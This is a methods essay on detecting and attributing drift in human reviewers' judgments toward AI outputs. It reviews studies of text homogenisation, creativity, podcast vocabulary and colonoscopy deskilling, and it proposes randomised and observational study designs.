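*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is the largest study of changes in variety. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. Three of these track writing over time: 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science papers. All three run from January 2018 to November 2024, except the news articles, which end in November 2023.

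The team scored every text on five features of complexity, including the range of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much the scores varied between texts each month. A lower variance means that texts have become more alike in complexity, whatever their average complexity is. To test for a change when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they fitted the model

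variance = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + b₃ × time since the launch

In this model, b₁ is the existing trend, b₂ is an immediate jump, and b₃ is a change in the trend. All three datasets had a significantly negative b₃. In the abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT launched, and the fall became almost three times as steep afterward. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the launch.

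A second analysis used a Granger test to check whether past levels of AI-written text improved forecasts of the variance over those based on its own history alone. They did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result deserves caution because each forecast used the previous 20 months of data, so the model had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 months. A Granger test also cannot rule out some other change that affected both AI use and writing style.

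Sourati and colleagues also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. The models were given neutral instructions such as "rephrase the following text". The paper's headline result is that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. The main table covers two instructions, and the variance fell significantly in ten of its 12 combinations of model, dataset and instruction, though in one of the ten it fell by slightly less than 21%. In another combination the fall was not significant, and the variance rose by 23% when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

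This experiment shows how rewriting by a model changes a text. The trends over time do not show that people write more uniformly when they work alone, because the later collections contain both AI-written and unaided texts. Suppose rewriting lowers variance by 35% and leaves average complexity unchanged. If a model rewrites 30% of the texts in a collection, the collection's variance falls by 0.30 × 35% = 10.5%, even though nobody's unaided style has changed.

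Peer reviews have the same problem. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for AI conferences. Filtering out AI text solves only part of the problem. Sourati and colleagues' detector works well on texts written entirely by a model, but nobody has systematically tested it on texts that people and models wrote together. An organisation that wants to use writing as evidence of drift therefore has to collect it under conditions that prevent AI use, as described earlier for verdicts.

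### Does similarity persist without the AI?

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 61 university students to use ChatGPT or work without it. On each of seven days, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object and then proposed ideas for improving a product. The ChatGPT group used it only on days two through six. After 30 days, everyone listed uses for a sponge, again without AI. The study collected 3,302 ideas and 427 product proposals.

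Raters who did not know who had used ChatGPT judged the assisted students' work more creative on most measures while they had the tool. The advantage had largely disappeared on the seventh day. The researchers also computed the average similarity of the ideas within each group, using embeddings:

| Uses for an everyday object | Worked alone throughout | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
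| Days 2 to 6, average, one group has ChatGPT | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

On day 7, the gap was about a quarter of its average size during the period when the group had ChatGPT. On day 30, it was less than half that average. A count of repeated character strings gave a similar result. On the last day, the ChatGPT group averaged 3.7 for uses of objects, compared with 2.8 for the others.

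Other measures in the paper are less consistent. The team mapped the embeddings in two dimensions and measured how widely each group's ideas spread. For uses of objects, the area was the same for both groups on day 7 (0.22) but smaller for the ChatGPT group on day 30 (0.15 versus 0.23). For product proposals, the standard deviation on the map was larger for the ChatGPT group every day, even when they were using the tool. Such maps distort distances, so the original similarities are better evidence, but the disagreement makes the finding less certain.

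Pairwise similarities can also make a small study look larger than it is. The 31 students in the ChatGPT group form 465 pairs, but each student belongs to 30 of them, so one student with unusual ideas affects many scores. A test that treats the pairs as independent will produce p-values that are too small. To avoid this, an analyst can repeatedly shuffle which students belong to which group, recalculate the gap between the groups each time, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one.

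Liu and colleagues conclude that people who had used ChatGPT kept producing AI-like ideas without it. Their indices support a narrower conclusion, because they compare students' ideas with one another and not with ChatGPT's. The students may have remembered ChatGPT's suggestions, or they may have learned a common way of approaching the task, such as listing one use per category. Comparing the students' uses for a sponge with ChatGPT's would have helped distinguish these explanations.

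A later review provides some support for persistence. In *Does generative AI make us think alike*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that people working with generative AI produced more similar work than people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect (d = 0.334). If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted piece resembles other people's work more than about 63% of unassisted pieces do. The result held up in checks for publication bias.

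The effect was larger for tasks with a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than for open-ended ones, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Expert review was not one of the task categories, but it resembles the tasks with a defined problem. Some of the studies tested people on new tasks after they had used AI, and the similarity appeared to carry over. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary because there were few such studies.

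A loss of variety is harmful in itself in creative work, but in expert review it may mean that more reviewers have found the right answer. If major revision was the correct verdict in the earlier example, the share of reviewers who were right rose from 40% to 70%. An organisation should therefore report the effective number together with accuracy and error agreement.

### Evidence from spontaneous speech

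People cannot easily paste AI text into an unscripted conversation, so speech avoids much of the uncertainty about who chose the words. Anderson and colleagues compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, a total of 22.1 million words. Of the 34 words that they took from earlier research linking them to AI, 20 appeared in the recordings. Overall, use of these words rose by roughly 23%, while use of their synonyms rose by about 3%, a change that was not statistically significant.

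Individual words differed widely from the average. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. The rise of "delve", from 2.9 to 4.3 per million, was not significant on its own. One podcast, *Lex Fridman*, supplied 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so some of the increase could reflect the vocabulary of its host and guests.

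Yakura and colleagues' study is much larger, covering 824,634 podcast episodes in its latest version. The team first removed recordings without real conversation, then trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from signs such as hesitations and corrections. They transcribed every episode with the same software, because a change of software could have looked like a change in vocabulary.

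Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected from the control words. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, and for 13 of them the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates well before the real one, they found no such rise, so a gradual trend that began before ChatGPT is unlikely to explain it.

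Use of "delve" later fell below the level that the control words predicted. By then the press had made it notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. A drift study that tracked only "delve" would have suggested that AI's influence had vanished, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. A long list of words, drawn from the fixed reference model and not shown to the reviewers, is safer.

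Podcasts cannot show whether a particular speaker changed because of AI, since hosts and guests also learn words from one another. The team therefore had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms for various things, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

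Because the researchers chose the synonyms at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. This is strong evidence that AI can influence unaided wording, at least for a few minutes. The participants were native English speakers recruited online. They took part in a single session, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

An organisation can ask reviewers in its own test sessions to explain their verdicts aloud without notes. Some radiologists already dictate their reports. The earlier precautions against hidden AI use still apply, because a reviewer can explain an AI's answer in their own words.

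### Scoring reasons and verdicts apart from wording

A referee may pick up an AI's phrases but still reject papers that the AI would accept, in which case oversight loses nothing. It matters much more if a referee starts to overlook the same statistical errors as the AI, and a measure of style would miss this change if the referee kept their own blunt style.

Embeddings do not solve this problem, although they capture more meaning than word counts do. Two reviews can have very similar embeddings even if one calls an error "fatal" and the other calls it "not fatal", because nearly all their words are the same. When Sourati and colleagues compared original texts with the models' rewrites, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. This suggests that the rewrites kept the general meaning, but a score of 0.95 would not prove that a review's verdict was unchanged.

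Reviewers should therefore record their verdict on a form before they write anything, so nobody has to infer it from the text. People who do not know the author or the date of a review can then list the separate points it makes, using a fixed set of categories. A study can compare these points with those in the AI's unseen review:

overlap = points that both reviews make / points that at least one review makes

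Suppose the AI makes five points about a manuscript and a referee makes four, one of which the AI also made. They share one of the eight distinct points, so the overlap is 12.5%. If they later make five and four points about a comparable manuscript and share three, the overlap is 3 / 6, or 50%. The overlap can rise like this even if the referee's wording and verdict stay the same.

As with verdicts, the most useful points to examine are the ones the AI gets wrong. If the AI's review lists a missing control experiment that is actually in the paper's appendix, a referee who makes the same point unaided has repeated an error of reasoning. The share of the AI's false points that reviewers also make measures error agreement in written reasons, and it can reveal shared mistakes even when the final verdict is correct.

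The people who list the points may recognise AI-like phrasing and guess that a review is recent. To prevent this, someone who takes no other part in the scoring can first restate each point in plain, standard wording. A language model could do this faster, but a person should check its output for lost negations and altered claims. The model should not be the one under study, because it could add its own interpretation of the case to the reviewers' reasons.

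## Study designs that show whether AI exposure caused the change

The measures above can show that reviewers' unaided judgments have moved closer to an AI's answers. To find out whether exposure to the AI caused the move, an organisation has to estimate how the same reviewers would have judged if they had never used it. The simplest estimate is how they judged before they started using the AI, but this works only if nothing else would have changed their judgment in the meantime.

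### Human standards move on their own

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether researchers judge the same idea the same way twice. They recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each rated two sets of seven research ideas in their own field, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas in each set came from a language model. The seventh was a human-written idea based on a recent paper. It appeared in both sets, but the researchers weren't told that it would.

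The average overall score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. Individual scores were so inconsistent that the team calculated one person's score for the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune the system that selected the AI's ideas. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher, which in a before-and-after comparison would have looked like an effect of the tuning. After the team subtracted each researcher's change in score on the idea they rated in both rounds, the estimate was a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. That interval includes a gain of 0.29, so the tuning may have worked, but the data cannot separate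 its effect from a general change in how generously people scored.

A change in reviewers' leniency can also look like drift toward AI. Suppose an AI accepts 80% of manuscripts and reviewers, judging independently of it, accept 50%. They agree on 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50% of manuscripts. If a journal asks its reviewers to be more lenient and they start to accept 60%, agreement rises to 56%, even if none of them has ever used the AI.

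### A before-and-after study in colonoscopy

The best-known before-and-after study of AI exposure concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years of experience, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, so the team could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

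The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether medical AI erodes unaided performance.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more because they were rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres had introduced AI just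 weeks earlier, between 25 November and 14 December, so a comparison of two three-month periods cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors who use AI may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination. Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, and an unusually high rate tends to move back toward the average by itself. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating.

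A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within what chance could produce.

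The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But neither study had a comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors performed their post-AI colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their pre-AI ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

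Even if AI caused the fall in detection in Poland, that would not show that the doctors came to judge as the AI does. The AI was off during the unaided colonoscopies, so nobody recorded what it would have marked, and the same fall in detection could occur with more agreement or less. Suppose that, of every 100 polyps, the AI would mark 90 and miss 10. A doctor used to find 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, so the doctor and the AI agreed on 74 polyps, the 72 that both found and the 2 that both missed. The doctor now finds only 72 polyps instead of 80. If all eight new misses are polyps that the AI would have marked, perhaps because the doctor has got used to waiting for its marks, agreement falls to 66. If all eight are polyps that the AI would also have missed, agreement rises to 82.

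### Four effects of repeated exposure

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate the effect of current AI help on a person from the effect of earlier exposure. Each compares the outcomes of decisions that the same people would make at a given time after two different histories of AI help, such as whether a diagnosis is correct.

immediate effect = average of [Y(help for the first time at t) − Y(never helped)]

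habituation effect = average of [Y(helped throughout) − Y(help for the first time at t)]

global effect = average of [Y(helped throughout) − Y(never helped)]

skilling effect = average of [Y(helped until t, no help at t) − Y(never helped)]

Suppose that in the twelfth month of a study, reviewers would make the following share of decisions correctly:

| History of AI help | Correct decisions in month 12 |
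|---|---|
| Never helped | 80% |
| Helped for the first time in month 12 | 88% |
| Helped in every month | 85% |
| Helped until month 11, no help in month 12 | 76% |

The immediate effect is +8 points and the habituation effect is −3, so the global effect, their sum, is +5. The skilling effect is −4, so reviewers who lose the AI do worse than if they had never had it. A trial that compared only permanent users with non-users would show the 5-point benefit, but not the decline in that benefit or the damage to unaided work.

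A negative habituation effect could mean that reviewers have begun to accept the AI's mistakes, or that they have tired of its alerts and begun to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which.

Few trials look for these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some participants used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or persisted after its removal. The count is approximate because an AI tool screened and initially classified the trials, and one of the researchers then corrected this classification for 36 entries. Where the number of decisions per person is known, half of the trials had 28 or fewer, which leaves little time for habits to form. de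 Jong (2026) similarly argues in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they cannot show whether an effect persists.

### The stepped double wedge design

No reviewer can live through more than one history, so a study has to assign different histories to different people at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design, in which some people always have AI help, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. With four periods there are eight schedules:

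| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in period 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in period 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in period 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop in period 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop in period 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

To estimate the skilling effect in period 3, a researcher takes the average outcome of the people who have just stopped and subtracts the average outcome of everyone who has had no AI so far. The people due to start in period 4 count as never exposed until then, so they join the "never" group in this comparison. The other effects come from the same column:

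| Effect in period 3 | Average outcome of | Minus average outcome of |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Start in period 3 | Never, start in period 4 |
| Habituation | Always, stop in period 4 | Start in period 3 |
| Global | Always, stop in period 4 | Never, start in period 4 |
| Skilling | Stop in period 3 | Never, start in period 4 |

Both groups in each comparison are measured in the same period, so a new guideline or an easier batch of cases affects them equally. The design can also address the disagreement between the colonoscopy studies. Reviewers who stop receiving AI help in period 2 still work unaided in periods 3 and 4, and comparing them with never-exposed reviewers in those periods would show whether an effect fades. This extends Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, which covers only the period in which help stops.

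A drawback of this design is that each comparison uses only some of the participants. Wang and Baiocchi derive how to divide people among the schedules to limit the worst-case total error across the four effects. With two periods, their formula assigns about 31% of people to never have AI, 25% to always have it, 25% to start using it in the second period and 18% to stop using it in the second. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four effects depend on it. An organisation interested only in the skilling effect would do better to divide everyone equally between "never" and "stop".

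The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that each recommendation is a single decision or action. Large language models usually violate both assumptions because they adapt to their users and write long answers. A drift study can mostly work around this by scoring every judgment against a fixed reference model, but the AI that reviewers use in daily work may still change during the study.

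### Why randomising help case by case contaminates the unaided cases

Many trials randomise cases instead of people, so each reviewer has AI help on some cases and none on others. Wang and Baiocchi counted 52 such trials among 274. The design is efficient because each reviewer serves as their own comparison, but it assumes that AI help on one case does not affect how the reviewer judges the next.

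*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) questions the assumption that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. It uses the example of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial saw a computed risk score only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu point out that judges like to be consistent, so the judge might have ignored the score even when it was available, or learned its pattern and applied it to odd-numbered cases. The researchers who ran the trial tested for effects of one case on another and found none, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect them.

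If reviewers carry what they have learned from assisted cases into unaided ones, comparing the two hides the drift. Suppose reviewers agree with the AI on 74% of cases before the trial. Six months later, they agree on 82% of the cases they judge without help and 92% of those they judge with it. The comparison shows that the AI raises agreement by 10 points. It misses the 8-point rise in unaided agreement because that rise is included in both figures and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

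Case-by-case randomisation can misjudge the AI's benefit even if unaided judgments stay the same. Wang and Baiocchi analyse people who follow an AI more readily the more they have used it. In a long trial, the estimated effect on accuracy then falls short of the effect of full use by

(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

where p is the share of cases with help, μ is the AI's accuracy and β is how much more often a fully habituated user follows the AI than a new one. If the AI helps with half the cases, is right 90% of the time and has a β of 0.2, the trial understates its benefit by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The participants have had only half the exposure that they would get in full use, so they have formed only half the habit.

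Damage to unaided work causes the opposite error, making AI look more helpful than it is. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% of those without it over the same months. The AI seems to help if only the two later rates are compared, but both are lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit in many earlier colonoscopy trials may come from a decline in the unaided group. This remains a hypothesis because it depends on the disputed fall in their own data.

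If reviewers judge some cases with AI and others without it, a drift study can still use the unaided cases to track their judgments. It then needs a comparison group of reviewers who never see the AI.

### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

To measure AI influence, a study can keep the comparison behind the skilling effect but change the outcome from accuracy to agreement with an unseen AI answer:

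influence on agreement = average of [A(helped until t, no help at t) − A(never helped)]

A is 1 if the reviewer's unaided verdict matches the reference model's unseen answer and 0 otherwise. This formula is an adaptation and does not appear in Wang and Baiocchi's paper. They record whether people's decisions match the algorithm's, but they use this to identify the decisions in which someone deferred to it.

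An organisation could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without AI for a year, and test both groups' unaided judgments at the start and the end.

| Unaided agreement with the reference model | Start | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed reviewers | 74% | 82% | +8 points |
| Never-exposed reviewers | 74% | 78% | +4 points |
| Difference | 0 | 4 points | 4 points |

The exposed reviewers' unaided judgments moved 8 points toward the AI's, but the judgments of reviewers who never saw the AI also moved 4 points. The unexposed reviewers may have learned from a new guideline or become more accurate through practice. Exposure accounts for the other 4 points of the exposed reviewers' drift. A before-and-after study of the exposed reviewers alone would have made the AI's influence look twice as large.

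If the groups start at different levels, the study should compare their changes, not just their final scores. If the exposed reviewers had started at 76% agreement and the final scores were the same, their change would be 6 points and the estimated influence 2 points.

Researchers can use the same test sessions to estimate error agreement and accuracy, which help show whether the 4 points come from imitation or genuine learning. The next section covers this question.

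An organisation may not need all the schedules of a double wedge to make this estimate. Reviewers already work without AI for a few hours in each test session, so two groups, one that uses AI in its daily work and one that doesn't, are enough to estimate the influence at every session. Staggered start dates would add information about how quickly the influence develops, and staggered stop dates would add information about how long it lasts. Both groups have to take the same sessions, because practising on test cases could itself change how often reviewers agree with the AI.

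### What to do without random assignment

An organisation often cannot randomly assign people to use an AI. It may have signed a contract for the whole company, or managers may have let enthusiastic teams go first. Three other designs can estimate the AI's influence, but each replaces random assignment with an assumption.

| Design | Comparison | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered adoption | Sites that have adopted the AI and sites that have not yet done so | Agreement would have changed equally at both without the AI | Compare their trends over several sessions before anyone adopts |
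| Interrupted time series | One site's agreement after adoption and the continuation of its earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time | Repeat the analysis with false adoption dates, and at a site without the AI |
| Dose-response | Reviewers who have seen many AI answers and reviewers who have seen few | Nothing else that affects agreement differs with the amount of exposure | Test whether later exposure predicts changes in agreement from before the AI arrived |

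Staggered adoption is usually the strongest of these designs because it includes reviewers who have not yet used the AI. Suppose agreement at one hospital is 70% and then 72% in two annual sessions before it adopts the AI, and 79% in the next session, after adoption. At a second hospital, which has not adopted the AI, agreement is 74%, 76% and 78% in the same sessions. Both hospitals gain 2 points between the first two sessions, which supports the assumption of equal trends. The first hospital then gains 7 points while the second gains 2, so the estimated influence of the AI is 5 points.

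The comparison is misleading if hospitals that already use the AI serve as controls for later adopters. Suppose the second hospital adopts the AI the next year and gains 7 points, again 5 from the AI and 2 from the shared trend. The first hospital gains 5 points that year because its reviewers are still moving toward the AI. Subtracting the first hospital's gain from the second's gives an AI influence of 2 points instead of 5. Researchers should therefore compare late adopters only with sites that have not yet started, just as the double wedge compares people who have just stopped using AI with people who have not yet had it.

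An organisation with only one site can use an interrupted time series, which Sourati and colleagues used to look for a change in writing after ChatGPT's launch. If agreement with AI was 70%, 71%, 72% and 73% in the four quarters before adoption, the trend predicts 77% a year after the last of them. If the actual figure is 82%, the estimated influence is 5 percentage points. Comparing 82% with the last result before adoption would give 9 percentage points. Four quarters are too few to establish a trend in real data, and an organisation without a long run of test sessions may have to score archived decisions with the reference model, as described earlier.

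More data points would not have fixed the Polish study, because screening stopped so soon after the AI arrived. The best protection against mistaking the effect of another change for the effect of AI is a log of every change in staffing, workload, equipment and guidelines. If another major change coincides with the AI's arrival, the study needs a comparison site that had the same change without the AI.

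A dose-response analysis is useful when everyone has used the AI but in different amounts. Suppose reviewers who have seen 500 AI answers have moved 5 points closer to the AI, those who have seen 1,000 have moved 6, and those who have seen 2,000 have moved 8. Each additional 1,000 answers is associated with 2 more points of movement, and extending the line back to zero suggests that reviewers with no exposure would have moved 4 points because of other causes. This extrapolation is the weakest step, since most of the AI's influence might come from the first hundred answers. The 4 points attributed to other causes would then include that early influence.

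Reviewers who choose to use an AI frequently may, for example, be younger than other reviewers, work on easier cases or already make judgments similar to the AI's. Exposure determined by something like the shift rota therefore gives better evidence than exposure reviewers choose, provided the shifts bring similar cases.

### Spillover between colleagues

To make their estimates, Wang and Baiocchi assume that one reviewer's use of an AI does not affect another reviewer's decisions. In a real department, a senior doctor who has picked up an AI's habits may teach them to trainees who have never used it, and some of those trainees will then drift toward the AI too.

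Such spillover usually makes the AI's influence look smaller than it is. If 1 of the 4 points that never-exposed reviewers gained in the earlier example came from colleagues who used the AI, the true influence on exposed reviewers is 5 points rather than 4. Strong spillover could hide the influence completely, since both groups' judgments would shift by similar amounts.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning everyone in a cluster or site to the same schedule when colleagues influence one another, so that people with different schedules rarely meet. But ten hospitals with 20 reviewers each provide much less information than 200 separately assigned reviewers. Only 11 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review assigned clusters.

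A study can also measure the spillover. Raji and Liu describe a two-level design that economists use for this purpose. A study of reviewers would randomly assign each site a share of staff to receive the AI, say a quarter or three-quarters, and then randomly choose who receives it within each site. If reviewers without the AI drift further toward it at sites with more users, their colleagues are probably influencing them. In an observational study, the nearest equivalent is to compare never-exposed reviewers who work beside AI users with those at sites where nobody has the AI.

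### Dropout and the loss of never-exposed reviewers

People who have come to rely on an AI may refuse to work without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it repeated an earlier experiment on whether AI tools speed up software developers. In the new experiment, 57 experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

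Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection problem worse. It concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated AI's effect, because the missing people and tasks were those AI would have helped most.

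The reviewers who drop out of a drift study may be the ones the AI has influenced most. Suppose the exposed group has 100 reviewers. Half now agree with the AI on 90% of cases and half still agree on 74%, for an average of 82%. If 20 of the reviewers with 90% agreement skip the final session, the average among the remaining 80 is 80%. If never-exposed reviewers agree with the AI on 78% of cases, the estimated influence is 2 percentage points instead of 4.

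A group's average can also change because some members do more or less of the work than before. Among the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after its removal. But three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The researchers found almost no change when they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors. A drift study should compare each reviewer with their own earlier results.

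METR considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each would use AI for everything or for nothing. Its staff expected this to reduce selection bias in the tasks, but also to make more people refuse and the effect harder to detect. They also considered higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks. These options suit a drift study because its test sessions can last a few hours and the organisation chooses the cases. A reviewer who would not give up AI for a year might give it up for a paid morning. This helps only with the exposed group, because the comparison group still has to work without the AI between sessions.

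The analysis should keep all reviewers in their assigned groups, even if some in the "never" group start using the AI. Moving them into the exposed group would undo the random assignment. The report should also give the number of reviewers who left each group and how far their agreement would have to differ from the remaining reviewers' to change the conclusion.

As AI use spreads, there may be no reviewers left who have never been exposed to it. An organisation that has not yet introduced its AI can prepare by testing every reviewer first and then introducing the AI in stages. Reviewers still waiting for access serve as a comparison group until the rollout ends. If the AI improves the work, staging is also easier to defend than permanently denying some reviewers access, since everyone eventually gets the AI.

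Reviewers who have never used the organisation's AI may still use a general chatbot at home. If they do, the study estimates only the influence that the organisation's AI adds to the chatbot's. Asking both groups about other AI use at every session doesn't remove this problem, but it helps show how large it is.

If everyone already uses the AI, the organisation can withdraw it from a randomly chosen group and keep testing both groups in sessions without AI. Suppose that after six months, reviewers who keep the AI still agree with it in 82% of cases, while agreement among those who lost it has fallen from 82% to 79%. This would mean that continued exposure was sustaining at least 3 percentage points of agreement. The comparison cannot detect any influence that outlasts the withdrawal, because it is present in both groups.

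## Separating AI influence from shared training, common evidence and genuine learning

Random assignment can show how much of a drift comes from exposure to the AI, but not whether reviewers learned something true or picked up the AI's mistakes. Many organisations also can't assign reviewers at random. To tell learning from copied mistakes, or to estimate the AI's influence without random assignment, an organisation has to look at several measurements together and ask which explanation fits all of them.

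### What each explanation predicts

Some AI mistakes occur because a case would mislead almost any model, while others are peculiar to one AI. An AI's *distinctive errors* are the cases it gets wrong and a comparison model gets right. The table shows what five explanations predict when reviewers' unaided judgments are compared with those of a fixed reference model. These predictions depend on the test cases staying comparable and on the never-exposed reviewers having similar training and experience to the exposed reviewers.

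| Explanation | Agreement where the AI is right | Agreement on its distinctive errors | Agreement with a comparison model | Trend in the never-exposed group | Accuracy against independent truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers imitate the AI | Rises | Rises | Rises less, or falls | No matching rise | Rises or falls, depending on how good the AI is |
| Reviewers learn something true from the AI | Rises | Usually flat or falls | Rises | No matching rise | Rises |
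| Shared training | High before exposure, and rises only if training changes | Usually flat | Same pattern as with the AI | Same level and trend | Depends on the training |
| Common evidence | Rises on the cases the evidence affects | Usually flat or falls | Rises if that model also reflects the evidence | Same rise on the same cases | Usually rises |
| Practice and feedback | Rises | Usually falls | Rises | Same rise | Rises |

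Agreement with the AI on cases it gets right can rise through AI influence, shared training, common evidence or genuine learning, so it does little to distinguish them by itself. Rising accuracy is not much more useful, because reviewers who blindly copy a more accurate AI also become more accurate. The clearest sign of imitation is that reviewers exposed to the AI increasingly make its distinctive errors, while reviewers never exposed to it do not.

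Several entries include the word "usually" because people can learn a good rule and still make new mistakes with it. Suppose a certain shadow on a scan indicates disease nine times out of ten. A radiologist who learns to look for it will become more accurate overall but will now misread the tenth scan, as will any AI that relies on the same shadow. A good comparison model will often rely on it too, and then the mistake is not distinctive to the AI. This is the main reason to look at distinctive errors as well as the AI's errors overall.

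### Shared training

People who study social networks have a similar problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries also change their weight. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weights might conclude that one student had influenced the other's weight. The paper calls this tendency of similar people to form ties homophily.

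A reviewer whose training resembles the AI's may find the AI's answers sensible and use it more than colleagues do. Heavy users will then agree with the AI more often even if it has never changed anyone's mind. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers generally cannot separate prior similarity from influence in observational data without strong assumptions about how influence works or how completely they have measured people's traits.

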